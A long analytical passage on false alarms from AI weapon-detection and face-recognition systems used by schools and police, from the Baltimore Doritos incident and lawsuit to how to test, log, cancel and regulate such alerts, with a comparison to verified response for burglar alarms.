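Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, describes the police response as alleged in the students' lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four onto their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks, but found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students for not running away, which "would have been a real problem."

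The principal's call would have been little use against a real gunman either, because it came 13 minutes after the alert and officers took another six minutes to arrive.

### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and published its findings the next month. Five people in the school system and ten in the police department had received the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. On a phone, zooming in "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told investigators about trying to contact safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

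The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on. It provided no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't verify this. Investigators also found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts forwarded to the district required a call to police, so an alert is a poor reason to send armed officers if nobody at the district has checked it, and a far worse one if three people have cancelled it.

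The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, replace text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same display, and hold biannual training for school executives and police. The district accepted these recommendations and retrained all administrators in November 2025.

The district bought a way of deciding when to send police to children, and by that measure the system failed. School officials had said that Omnilert worked as intended, and the district said the inspector general's report affirmed its own account. Both statements are defensible if "the system" means the software and the safety office, since the software raised a possible threat and staff correctly dismissed it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a further finding that the district loses control of an alert once police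 are involved, which supports judging the system by the broader measure.

Omnilert blamed the lighting and other flaws in the picture for the bag's resemblance to a gun. Allen, who saw the picture during the police stop, did not think the bag resembled one. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to both the object and the position and angle of his hand, and Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed.

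The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which looks for objects and does not consider a person's race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have reported the students if they had been white. The finding about the software doesn't answer that question. Software that ignores race could also still make more mistakes on people with dark skin in poor light, and detecting that would require comparing false alerts between groups.

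### The students' lawsuit

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert Litigation*, from their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, outlines the case. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the officer forwarded it to police. It also alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. If alerts labelled "90 percent" were usually right, far more than 1 percent of all alerts should have required police, unless few alerts scored that high.

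*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the allegation that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That conflicts with the district's account of a procedure for validating or cancelling alerts. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) makes the narrower claim that the protocols were insufficient to stop police from responding to cancelled alerts, which fits the known facts better.

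The students want damages and an order barring the district and county from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verification, cancellation and training. Omnilert said it was reviewing the suit and was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

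### Why a correct check did not stop the police

An alert could reach the police by two routes. The cancellation closed the official route, which ran through the safety office, but the alert system had no way to stop the principal from telling the resource officer, who could then contact the precinct.

The district says it sent alerts to principals "for awareness purposes", but a message saying that there may be a gun at your school looks like a request for action. A principal who wrongly ignores it may have to live with the deaths of students, while most people would see a mistaken report as careful. Sending principals these alerts is therefore likely to prompt some of them to act, even though they aren't supposed to.

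The cancellation also failed to reach the patrol officers who responded. Ten people in the police department had received the alert, and a police official had helped to cancel it, but the patrol officers were answering a telephone report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Such a report has no alert number that a dispatcher can look up. If the principal did send a screenshot, that made the problem worse, because a screenshot does not update when the alert is cancelled.

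The invented schools show how much these extra routes can matter. About 40 false alerts a year reach those schools. Suppose that fifteen people receive each one, that the person in charge cancels every false alert, and that each of the other fourteen has a 1 percent chance of calling police anyway. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them calls is:

1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 13 percent

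Over a year, the schools would have about five needless armed responses, even though the official reviewer never made a mistake. With five recipients instead of fifteen, they would have one or two.

### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, police went to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, in response to an alert from the company ZeroEyes. The alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school locked down, and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, the officer found a student with a clarinet, dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a dress-up day. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes the response, and WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*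 (2025) adds that the costume included a tactical vest.

The officers at Kenwood didn't find out what the district's reviewers had correctly concluded. In Oviedo, the company's reviewers were wrong, but the correction reached the officer before he met the student. The correction may not have changed what he did, but an officer looking for a boy with an instrument has much less reason to shoot than one looking for someone with a rifle.

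ZeroEyes does not accept that it made a mistake. Its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told the Post that sending police was better than not sending them, and that school and police officials want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". The district said its system had worked as intended. Passing on a doubtful alert is easier to defend when the image looks like somebody aiming a rifle at a door, as Alaimo said this one did. But Chad Marlow of the ACLU argued that reviewers who are told a computer has detected a gun, and that seconds may matter, will tend to call the object a weapon. A company that passes on doubtful alerts relies on somebody else to correct them quickly.

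Baltimore County had another false alarm a few weeks after Kenwood, when an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School on a Friday evening. Officers moved students elsewhere while they searched the building. They found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Better handling of cancellations would have helped only if somebody had recognised the mistake before the search.

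### Who may call police about an alert

At any time, only one person on duty should have the authority to send an alert to police. The restriction should cover only the alert. A teacher who sees a gun or hears shots is a witness with new information and should call 911 immediately, so in most real attacks the rule would not delay the people with the best evidence. It wouldn't have delayed anyone at Kenwood either, where the authorised staff took two minutes at most and the principal took 13.

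The main risk is that the person in charge cancels an alert about a real gun. Suppose the reviewer at the invented schools wrongly cancels 2 percent of such alerts. With nearly five real guns a year, that would happen about once a decade. If the fourteen other recipients could also call police, one of them might catch the mistake, but they would also cause more than 50 needless armed responses over the same decade. Even if they always caught the mistake, the benefit would not quite outweigh the harm of those responses, under the earlier assumption that a correct response does 49 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

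Recipients could catch the same mistake with much less harm by taking their doubts to the reviewer. They would need a direct line that somebody always answers, since Kenwood's principal tried to contact safety staff and also called the resource officer. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible when the dispute is about an image they have all seen, but it would be dangerous if someone had new evidence, such as live video of the person raising a rifle, because people could die while the reviewers tried to agree.

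### One status that everyone can see

Everyone who handles an alert should see the same live record, which shows whether the alert is unreviewed, validated or cancelled. The status should appear on the image itself and stay visible when someone zooms in. Each image should also show the alert's number and the time, so that anyone who receives a screenshot can check what has happened since.

The students' lawyers want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. In a real attack, even a short wait for a slow computer could matter. The dispatcher could send officers at once and check the status while they are on their way, as long as nobody tells them before the check is finished that the gun is confirmed. The dispatcher should also tell them if the record is unavailable.

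### Sending a cancellation and checking that it arrived

A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, and to the dispatch centre even if nobody has called police yet. Each recipient should have to acknowledge it. If Kenwood's system had required acknowledgement within two minutes, safety staff could have seen at 7:08 that the principal had not responded. They would have had nine minutes to phone the principal before the principal contacted the resource officer.

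Acknowledging messages takes time, and people who have to confirm too many will start tapping the button without reading, which is another reason to cut the number of recipients. Cancellations also add work for dispatchers. In Montgomery County, Maryland, burglar alarm companies cancelled 24 percent of their requests for police, which spared officers some trips but increased dispatchers' workload, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. An automatic link between the alert system and the dispatch software would avoid most of the extra calls to dispatchers.

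A mistaken cancellation could turn officers back from a real gunman, so every cancellation should include the reason, such as "clearly a clarinet" or "later frames show an empty hand". Officers could reasonably turn back if the reason is clear but continue with caution if it is weak. Requiring reviewers to identify the object before they cancel would go too far. The inspector general described what Allen was holding in the image only as an "unidentified item", so such a rule might have kept the Kenwood alert open.

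### When an alert is old or nobody has reviewed it

An alert describes one moment, and after a few minutes the person may have left or put the object down. If every unvalidated alert expired after five minutes, a 13-minute-old alert at Kenwood could not have justified a call to police by itself. But expiry wouldn't mean that the danger had passed, because a gunman can stay in a building for much longer than that. It should prompt another look at live video, and a new alert if the threat is still visible.

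Any rule that gives one person authority needs a plan for when that person is unavailable. The software could pass an alert to a deputy after 60 seconds without an answer, and to police after another 60 seconds, labelled "nobody has reviewed this". If the main reviewer answers 95 percent of the time and the deputy 90 percent, one alert in 200 would reach police without a review. For the invented schools, that is one every four or five years. The rate would be higher if the two tend to be away at the same time, as they might be on a holiday or at seven in the evening.

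In a real attack, this fallback would delay the report to police by at most two minutes, but those minutes could matter a great deal. A district can shorten the wait by alerting both reviewers at once and letting the first to answer decide. It could also ask officers to start driving when the first minute runs out. With the invented figures used earlier, a quick check was better than immediate confrontation when an alert had less than a 16 percent chance of being right. Baltimore County's alerts were far less likely than that to be right.

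The district should practise all of this with its police before the cameras go live, including in the evening.

### What cities learned from burglar alarms

Police have much more experience with burglar alarms. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020) write in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* that 94 to 99 percent of American police responses to alarms are to false alarms. Some cities therefore adopted "verified response", under which police go to a burglar alarm only after someone, often a private guard, has found evidence of a break-in at the site or on video.

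Salt Lake City introduced the rule in December 2000. Its officers responded to 9,439 alarms that year and 898 the next, according to Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*, which says the change freed 8,482 officer hours in the first year. Results elsewhere varied widely. Blackstone and colleagues obtained these counts of false alarms from eight police departments:

| City | Year before the rule | Second year after | Change |
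|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
| Salt Lake City, Utah | 9,439 | 803 | −92% |
| Burien, Washington | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
| Dallas, Texas | 57,307 | 31,358 (first year) | −45% |
| Breckenridge, Colorado | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
| Aurora, Colorado | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a fall of about 90 percent as typical, but only three of these eight cities came close to that. The size of the fall probably depends on what counts as verification. When alarm companies in Fremont, California, verified alarms by listening to live sound from the building, 96 percent of the alarms they passed to police were still false. Phoning the owner at two numbers before calling police reduces false calls by only 25 to 40 percent, and an owner who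 is away can't say whether a burglar is in the house.

A drop in police responses is also a poor measure of success. Stan Martin, who led an alarm industry coalition, told SDM that dispatches will naturally fall "when you stop responding to alarms". Whether burglars benefited matters more. Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted combination of similar cities that had not adopted the rule, and estimated that it reduced burglaries by 26 percent. Recorded burglaries actually rose from 2,169 in 2000 to 2,359 in 2006, so the estimate depends on how accurately the other cities indicate what would have happened without the rule. The police figures give no sign of a large increase.

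Verification can bring help sooner. Before the rule, Salt Lake City police took an average of 40 minutes to reach an alarm, because so many were false that officers gave them low priority. Private guards typically arrive in six to 15 minutes. Police also reached other emergencies faster after the rule, although the size of the gain is unclear. The average response to high-priority calls fell from five minutes to three, according to the city's award submission in Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Excellence in Problem-Oriented Policing* (2001), but by nearly one minute according to the police department's later summary.

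Seattle has since adopted a similar policy. Its 911 centre received about 13,000 burglar alarm calls a year, and in 2023 police confirmed a crime in fewer than 4 percent of them, according to The Post Millennial's *Seattle cops won't respond to alarm calls without supporting evidence*. An alarm company objected that Dallas and San Jose had tried and rejected such policies.

Opponents of a similar rule for weapon cameras can point out that these cities exempted the alarms most like a gun alert. Salt Lake City police still respond to panic and robbery buttons without verification, even though 99 percent of those alarms are false too. The city accepted the false alarms because a life may be at stake and nobody can quickly see what is happening. A weapon camera also warns of a threat to life, but it supplies a picture, which reviewers can look at in less time than a guard needs to reach his car.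 If they can't tell what the picture shows, or nobody is there to look, officers should respond as they would to a panic button, without waiting for verification, but knowing that the alert is unconfirmed.

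## Testing, logging and regulating an alert system

A school district or police force can find out how often an alert system is wrong before armed responders act on its alerts. Staff run the system without sending anyone, record every alert and then work out what caused it. Checking a license plate alert takes seconds, because staff can compare the photograph with the database record, but checking a gunshot alert may require a search for casings the next morning. Plainfield's police unintentionally ran a similar trial when they bought crime forecasts and rarely used them.

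A reviewer still has to watch the alerts as they arrive, and should call the police at once on seeing a student holding a rifle, as any witness would. The trial only rules out sending officers on the software's alert alone.

### The Wi-Fi detector at Hempfield

In December 2025, the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint put sensors at five doorways of Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania. Its product, Wi-AI, looks for concealed guns by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, reported that the system had 95 percent accuracy and a 4 percent false positive rate in the company's laboratory results. The system would cost $60,000 a year, and pilot districts would sign a contract only if it met agreed performance targets.

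By November 2026 the school had switched the detector off, and the district will get its money back. The system kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Superintendent Mark Holtzman said of the 95 percent target, "It's not near 95%." CurvePoint chief executive Skip Smith blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment.

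A buyer should have worried about the laboratory figures before installing a sensor. If 1,000 students walk in each morning, a 4 percent false positive rate means 40 false alerts a day, or 7,200 in a school year of 180 days. If one student a year brings a gun, about one alert in 7,600 would be right. Accuracy is a poor target when guns are this rare, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right about 179,999 of the year's 180,000 entries.

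Hempfield kept its walk-through metal detectors running during the trial, so there was no gap in security, and it didn't commit itself to a system that might fail. Other buyers should do the same. But the company was also using the students' data to train the software during the trial, so the results come from a changing product. A final test should use a fixed version at a fixed threshold, and somebody should publish the counts because other buyers need them. In late September, seven weeks before the report from Hempfield, a mental health provider elsewhere in Pennsylvania was planning to install the same detector, according to The Bradford Era's *Guidance Center to add firearm detection technology* (2026).

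### How many alerts a trial needs

The number of alerts a trial needs depends on the precision p that the buyer expects and on how large an error the buyer can accept:

alerts needed ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

To measure a precision of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points, the trial needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 140 alerts, where 1.96 is the value for the usual 95 percent confidence. If the precision is near 35 percent, the trial needs about 350. A buyer who can't estimate the precision in advance should plan for 385 alerts, which is enough for any value.

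Each of these alerts needs a known outcome. Suppose that 110 of 140 alerts prove right, 12 prove wrong and 18 remain unresolved. Dropping the unresolved ones gives a precision of 90 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 79 to 91 percent, even before allowing for chance. The alerts should also concern different people or objects, because forty alerts about one student's trombone case provide little more evidence than one. The 50,000 alerts from Los Angeles patrol cars concerned only 5,911 plates.

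The buyer should set the pass mark before the trial starts, based on the action the alert will lead to. Under the invented harm figures used earlier, a gunpoint stop required a probability above 75 percent. A trial result of 78 percent from 140 alerts would not show that the system meets this threshold, because the true figure could easily be 71 percent.

Some systems produce too few alerts to measure precision quickly. In the invented schools, about 45 alerts a year get past the reviewers, so measuring their precision of 11 percent to within 5 points would take more than three years. Several districts could pool their results to estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate. They should then calculate precision separately for each district, using its own base rate, because the same equipment will have lower precision in a district with fewer guns.

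### Why misses need staged tests

A trial that relies on real guns turning up provides almost no information about how often the software misses them, because the invented schools have only five a year. Even if the software caught all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45 percent. If testers instead carried inert guns past the cameras 300 times and the software caught every one, they could be fairly confident that the miss rate under those conditions was below 1 percent.

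Test conditions matter as much as the number of tests. Testers should vary the weapon, the light, the clothing and how they carry the weapon, and should work when the building is empty and the police know about the test. Schools in Utica, New York, learned what their entrance scanners missed from real incidents. Proctor High School had paid $3.7 million for an Evolv system and stopped using it after a student brought in a knife that was later used in an attack, according to *Scanner Sees Guns, Misses Knives*. A police officer had also walked through one of the district's scanners with his service weapon without setting it off, Education Week (2023) reported.

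Staged tests also work for facial recognition. London's log can't show how many wanted people passed the cameras unnoticed, so Britain's National Physical Laboratory put about 400 volunteers on a watchlist and had them walk past. The system recognised 89 percent of them at a threshold of 0.6, according to the laboratory's 2023 report. The same software would miss more people at the stricter threshold of 0.64, which the Metropolitan Police used in 2026.

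### What to log once officers respond

A silent trial cannot show how officers behave, so the records have to continue after it ends.

| Link | What to record | What it makes it possible to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Image or sound quality, device, software version | Error rates for poor recordings |
| Score and threshold | The score, the threshold in force, a sample of scores just below it | Calibration, and the effect of moving the threshold |
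| Reviewer | The answer before seeing the score, the final answer, the time taken | Reviewer catch rate |
| Message | The exact words, every recipient, each cancellation and acknowledgement | Cancellation delay |
| Responder | Stops, searches, handcuffs, weapons drawn or fired | Precision per action, armed encounters per true threat |
| Outcome | What officers found, with "unknown" as a permitted answer | Precision |
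| Person flagged | Apparent race, sex and age group | Differences between groups |

Some of this already exists in electronic form. Matthews notes that Omnilert's notifications can carry the video, enlarged images and the status of the alert, and its software has to compare each detection with a threshold. Saving those items would take little extra work. The officer's part is harder to record. The Los Angeles system fills in "no action taken" when an officer enters nothing, but an alert system should leave the field blank until somebody fills it in.

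Outcome codes should also record what the object was, so that an auditor can calculate precision both with and without replicas counted as correct. One school district has had alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard's rifle, according to Education Week (2025). These objects did look like weapons, but none of them was a reason to send police. Suppose 100 alerts concern five real guns, 15 replicas and 80 other objects. The precision is 20 percent if replicas count as correct and 5 percent if they don't.

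An auditor should calculate precision separately for each action officers take in response to an alert. If 180 of 200 plate alerts are right, overall precision is 90 percent. But if 20 of those alerts led to gunpoint stops and only 12 of the 20 were right, officers pointed guns at innocent drivers in 8 of the 20 stops.

The reviewer catch rate is the share of false alerts that reviewers reject. When false alerts rarely occur on their own, auditors need to plant some to measure this rate.

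Cancellation delay is the time from the decision to cancel an alert until the last officer on the way acknowledges the cancellation. A cancellation that never arrives must count as a failure, because an average of only delivered cancellations would leave it out. At Kenwood High School, for example, staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the patrol officers never learned of the cancellation.

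A school board can judge the harm from false alerts by the number of armed encounters per true threat. If police confronted somebody after every reviewed alert in the invented schools, there would be about nine armed encounters for each real gun. A second check that passes 95 percent of guns and 5 percent of harmless objects would reduce this to about 1.5, provided its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. The ratio is meaningless in a year without guns, so the report to the board should give both the number of armed encounters and the number of true threats.

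An auditor comparing groups needs to know each group's share of the false alerts and its rate of false alerts per person scanned. The argument over London's ten false alerts could not be settled without knowing how many people from each group had walked past the cameras. A force can estimate this from a sample of footage, without recording the race of every passer-by. The auditor should also compare how often officers handcuff people or draw weapons after an alert, because they may treat groups differently even when the alerts are equally reliable.

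### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rules for face recognition alerts, but most of them don't apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Systems must also have interfaces that help users interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

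The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore remove the second check for the users most likely to respond armed.

Even where the rule applies, it may add little. Under an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can serve as proof of the checks. The Act doesn't require the second person to work without knowing the first person's answer, although the word "separately" suggests independent judgements. In the running example, a second reviewer who knew the first verdict raised the share of correct matches only from 49 to 51 percent.

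The European Commission's *Article 26* requires users of the systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Police who search recorded images for a suspect need authorisation from a court or an independent authority within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification from objective facts linked to the crime. Police must also note each use in the case file and report every year, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the search result. Another article requires the logs of these systems to record the time of use, the database, the image that led to a match and the names of the people who verified it, but it doesn't require them to record whether the match was right.

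These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The Act already bans most live face recognition by police in public places. Where it allows exceptions, a court or independent authority must approve each use, in principle beforehand, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. The two-person rule concerns only biometric identification, so it will not cover gunshot sensors, plate readers or weapon cameras.

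### British guidance and the planned law

Britain has no statute written for police face recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* calls the current legal basis a "patchwork" of common law, data protection and human rights law. According to Computer Weekly, a member of the public would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and documents from individual forces to understand that legal basis.

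The national *AI Playbook for Policing* advises forces to check for racial differences, but *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* found that the playbook offers little help with how to do so and that forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithms they use, but police forces are not required to and had published two such records by 2025.

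In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of these technologies. The planned Police Reform Bill would cover law enforcement in England and Wales, and businesses would have a separate code, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government's biometrics commissioner, William Webster, supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards. In *Home Office Consultation*, he had asked for "a meaningful regulatory regime". A watchdog would need the records described above to run such a regime.

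The scope of the law is also in dispute. JUSTICE (2026), a legal reform charity, wants it to cover any policing tool that identifies, matches, monitors or profiles people, whatever the technology. That would probably include plate readers and lists of likely offenders, but it might not include gunshot sensors, which identify nobody. A law that regulated how alerts are handed to officers would cover every output that can send an officer to confront somebody.

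### State laws, a Maryland study and technical standards

American states have mostly legislated only on face recognition. Washington's 2020 law requires agencies to test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects, which is close to the silent trial described above. It also requires trained people to review those decisions. Under Maryland's 2024 law, police can rely on a face match for probable cause only if independently obtained evidence supports it. Indiana and Detroit have similar rules.

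Virginia's 2022 law requires facial recognition software to have achieved at least 98 percent true positives in a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. But a true positive rate measures sensitivity. In the invented search of a million faces, raising sensitivity from 90 to 98 percent would raise the share of matches that are correct from 35 to 37 percent. Virginia also bars police from citing a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause, which protects people far more than the accuracy requirement does.

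Maryland has studied weapon detection but has no rule on it. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems, four of which were using AI video detection. It concluded that a person must verify every alert from every kind of detector. Operators' training lasted between an hour and a day. The second year of the study was to gather formal evaluations of effectiveness and bias, with a final report due by 1 December 2026.

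It describes having several people receive and follow up each video alert "for redundancy". Redundant reviewers can catch a missed gun, but at Kenwood one of the extra recipients contacted police about an alert that others had cancelled. The state law behind the study covers the question of how schools can report weapons rapidly to police, and it should also cover how they can withdraw a report just as fast.

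Technical standards are narrower in scope. The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes tests on stored images, tests with volunteers in a realistic setting and tests of a system in actual use. NIST's rankings come from the first kind of test, the British results with volunteers from the second and London's log from the third. A department should ask a vendor which kind produced an advertised figure. Guidelines from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body of forensic practitioners, describe how an examiner should compare facial features and have someone else verify the result. AVS-01, the burglar alarm standard, grades alarms by how far staff have confirmed them.

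| Rules or guidance | Accuracy | Calibrated confidence | Interface and review | Corroboration | Cancellation that reaches officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| British police guidance on face recognition | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| US state face recognition laws | Some states | No | Some states | Some states | No |
| Maryland weapon-detection study | Planned | No | Yes | No | No |
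| Biometric testing standard | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Face-comparison guidelines | No | No | Yes | No | No |

None of these rules requires the confidence shown on an alert to match how often such alerts are right, or a cancellation to reach the officers already on their way. A buyer can put both requirements in the contract. The cancellation term might require the system to deliver 99 percent of test cancellations to every recipient within 30 seconds, and allow the buyer to run the test without warning.

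### Whether courts ask for field records

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered what police must prove about the reliability of a drug-detection dog's alerts. An officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired plate, and the dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the door handle. The officer searched the truck and found methamphetamine ingredients that Aldo was not trained to detect. Aldo signalled at the same truck again during a later stop, and the officer found nothing of interest.

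Florida's highest court had ruled that police must produce the dog's field records, including how often he had signalled when there were no drugs. The officer had recorded only the alerts that led to arrests. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling, holding that a judge should weigh all the circumstances and that a dog's satisfactory performance in a certification or training programme can be enough to trust his alert. The defendant may challenge that evidence, and field records may sometimes be relevant, but police are not required to have them.

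The Court gave two reasons for preferring controlled tests. Field records don't show the drugs a dog missed, and an apparent false alert may be a correct response to drugs that were in the car earlier. The first reason applies equally to machines, so staged tests are needed to measure their misses. The second applies to gunshot sensors, since a street that police find empty may have had a gunman in it two minutes earlier. It hardly applies to plate readers or face searches, because police can usually establish that the alert identified the wrong car or person.

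Controlled tests can also overstate how often a dog's signals will be right on the road if drugs are rarer there than in the test, a weakness the Court didn't address. Suppose a dog finds drugs in 45 of the 50 test cars that contain them and signals falsely at five of the 50 that don't. Nine in ten of its signals are right. On a road where one car in twenty carries drugs, the same dog would signal correctly at 45 of every 1,000 cars and falsely at 95, so only 32 percent of its signals would be right. Certification tests can measure the dog's likelihood ratio, but working out how often its signals are right on the road requires field records or a good estimate of the base rate.

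*Harris* doesn't settle how courts should treat software. A defendant can argue that a NIST test on visa photographs doesn't show that the software is reliable on a blurred still, but only if he knows that police used a face search. Under current law, departments run little risk in court by keeping no field records, and they may have to hand over evidence of their own mistakes if they keep good ones. Legislators would have to require field records to remove this incentive not to keep them.

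### Objections from police and makers

Testing takes staff time, which is often what schools and small police forces have least of. The Maryland study found that staffing costs were the main obstacle to adopting detectors, with one school system estimating $82,000 a year for a full-time employee. That is a modest expense for a large buyer. Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year for its weapon-detection system, so a full-time tester and record keeper would add about 15 percent. A district with two schools can't afford that and would need its state or a group of neighbouring districts to run the tests. If nobody pays for testing, the district won't know how well the system works.

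Some details of an alert system have a stronger case for secrecy than others. A published list of the weapons a scanner misses would help an attacker, but an independent auditor can see those results in confidence. The number of false alerts and the alert threshold would help an attacker very little. London publishes the threshold for every deployment, and its cameras still lead to hundreds of arrests. Makers may want to protect trade secrets, but a buyer can measure error rates without seeing any code.

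The logs create a privacy problem because they contain images of people who did nothing wrong. A department could delete the images from false alerts after auditors have checked them and keep only the counts. But it could not then test new versions of the software on old mistakes, so it may want to keep a small, closely guarded sample of the images.

A trial delays whatever protection the system offers. In two months, about 0.8 guns would appear at the invented schools on average, but a reviewer would be watching the trial's alerts and could report a plainly visible gun, so little of that protection would be lost. A second check also takes seconds during an emergency, but officers can usually drive towards the scene in the meantime.

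### The case for bans

Some critics think standards would make matters worse by giving legal approval to systems that police should not have. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that face recognition spread through British policing without specific legislation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a halt to the rollout until there are meaningful protections, and warns Britain against copying the EU, whose safeguards it calls "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The law enforcement exception to the two-person rule supports that criticism. Liberty, another British rights group, nevertheless favours a model inspired by the EU Act, with a short list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation.

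The strongest reason for a ban is that even a perfectly accurate camera network would let police follow anyone through a city. A silent trial can't show whether people should accept that. Standards also have to be enforced. The Washington Post's investigation found that most of the police departments with usable records had broken their own rules on corroboration. Compliance with a ban is easier to check than how carefully a detective looked for other evidence.

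Supporters of the systems point to benefits that a ban would end. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one school district's detection system identified six real firearms. Education Week (2026) reported that students from Apalachee High School in Georgia, where a gunman attacked in 2024, told legislators that AI detection made them feel safe coming to school. Neither fact shows that the systems prevent shootings, and the Maryland study found no definitive research that they reduce incidents. Still, finding a gun at a school door is a real benefit, and anyone proposing a ban would have to justify losing it.

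People who know both policing and its harms seem willing to distinguish between uses of police technology. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* describes a British workshop of 30 police officers, academics and representatives of communities affected by racial bias. All three workshop groups that rated live face recognition called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts with rigorous checks. All four that rated predictions about individuals' future offending called the risk unacceptable, mostly because they objected to the idea itself. The participants came largely through a police programme on race, so they don't represent the public.

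Their distinction is close to the one the arithmetic supports. Predictions about individuals have not yet been accurate enough to justify a confrontation, and better logging would not change that. The EU already bans those based solely on profiling. But with a weapon camera, a person can check the picture before anyone draws a gun, and a district can measure how well that check works. Until it has done so, it should keep the system in silent trial and send no officers in response to its alerts. The maker can end this restriction by producing good results.
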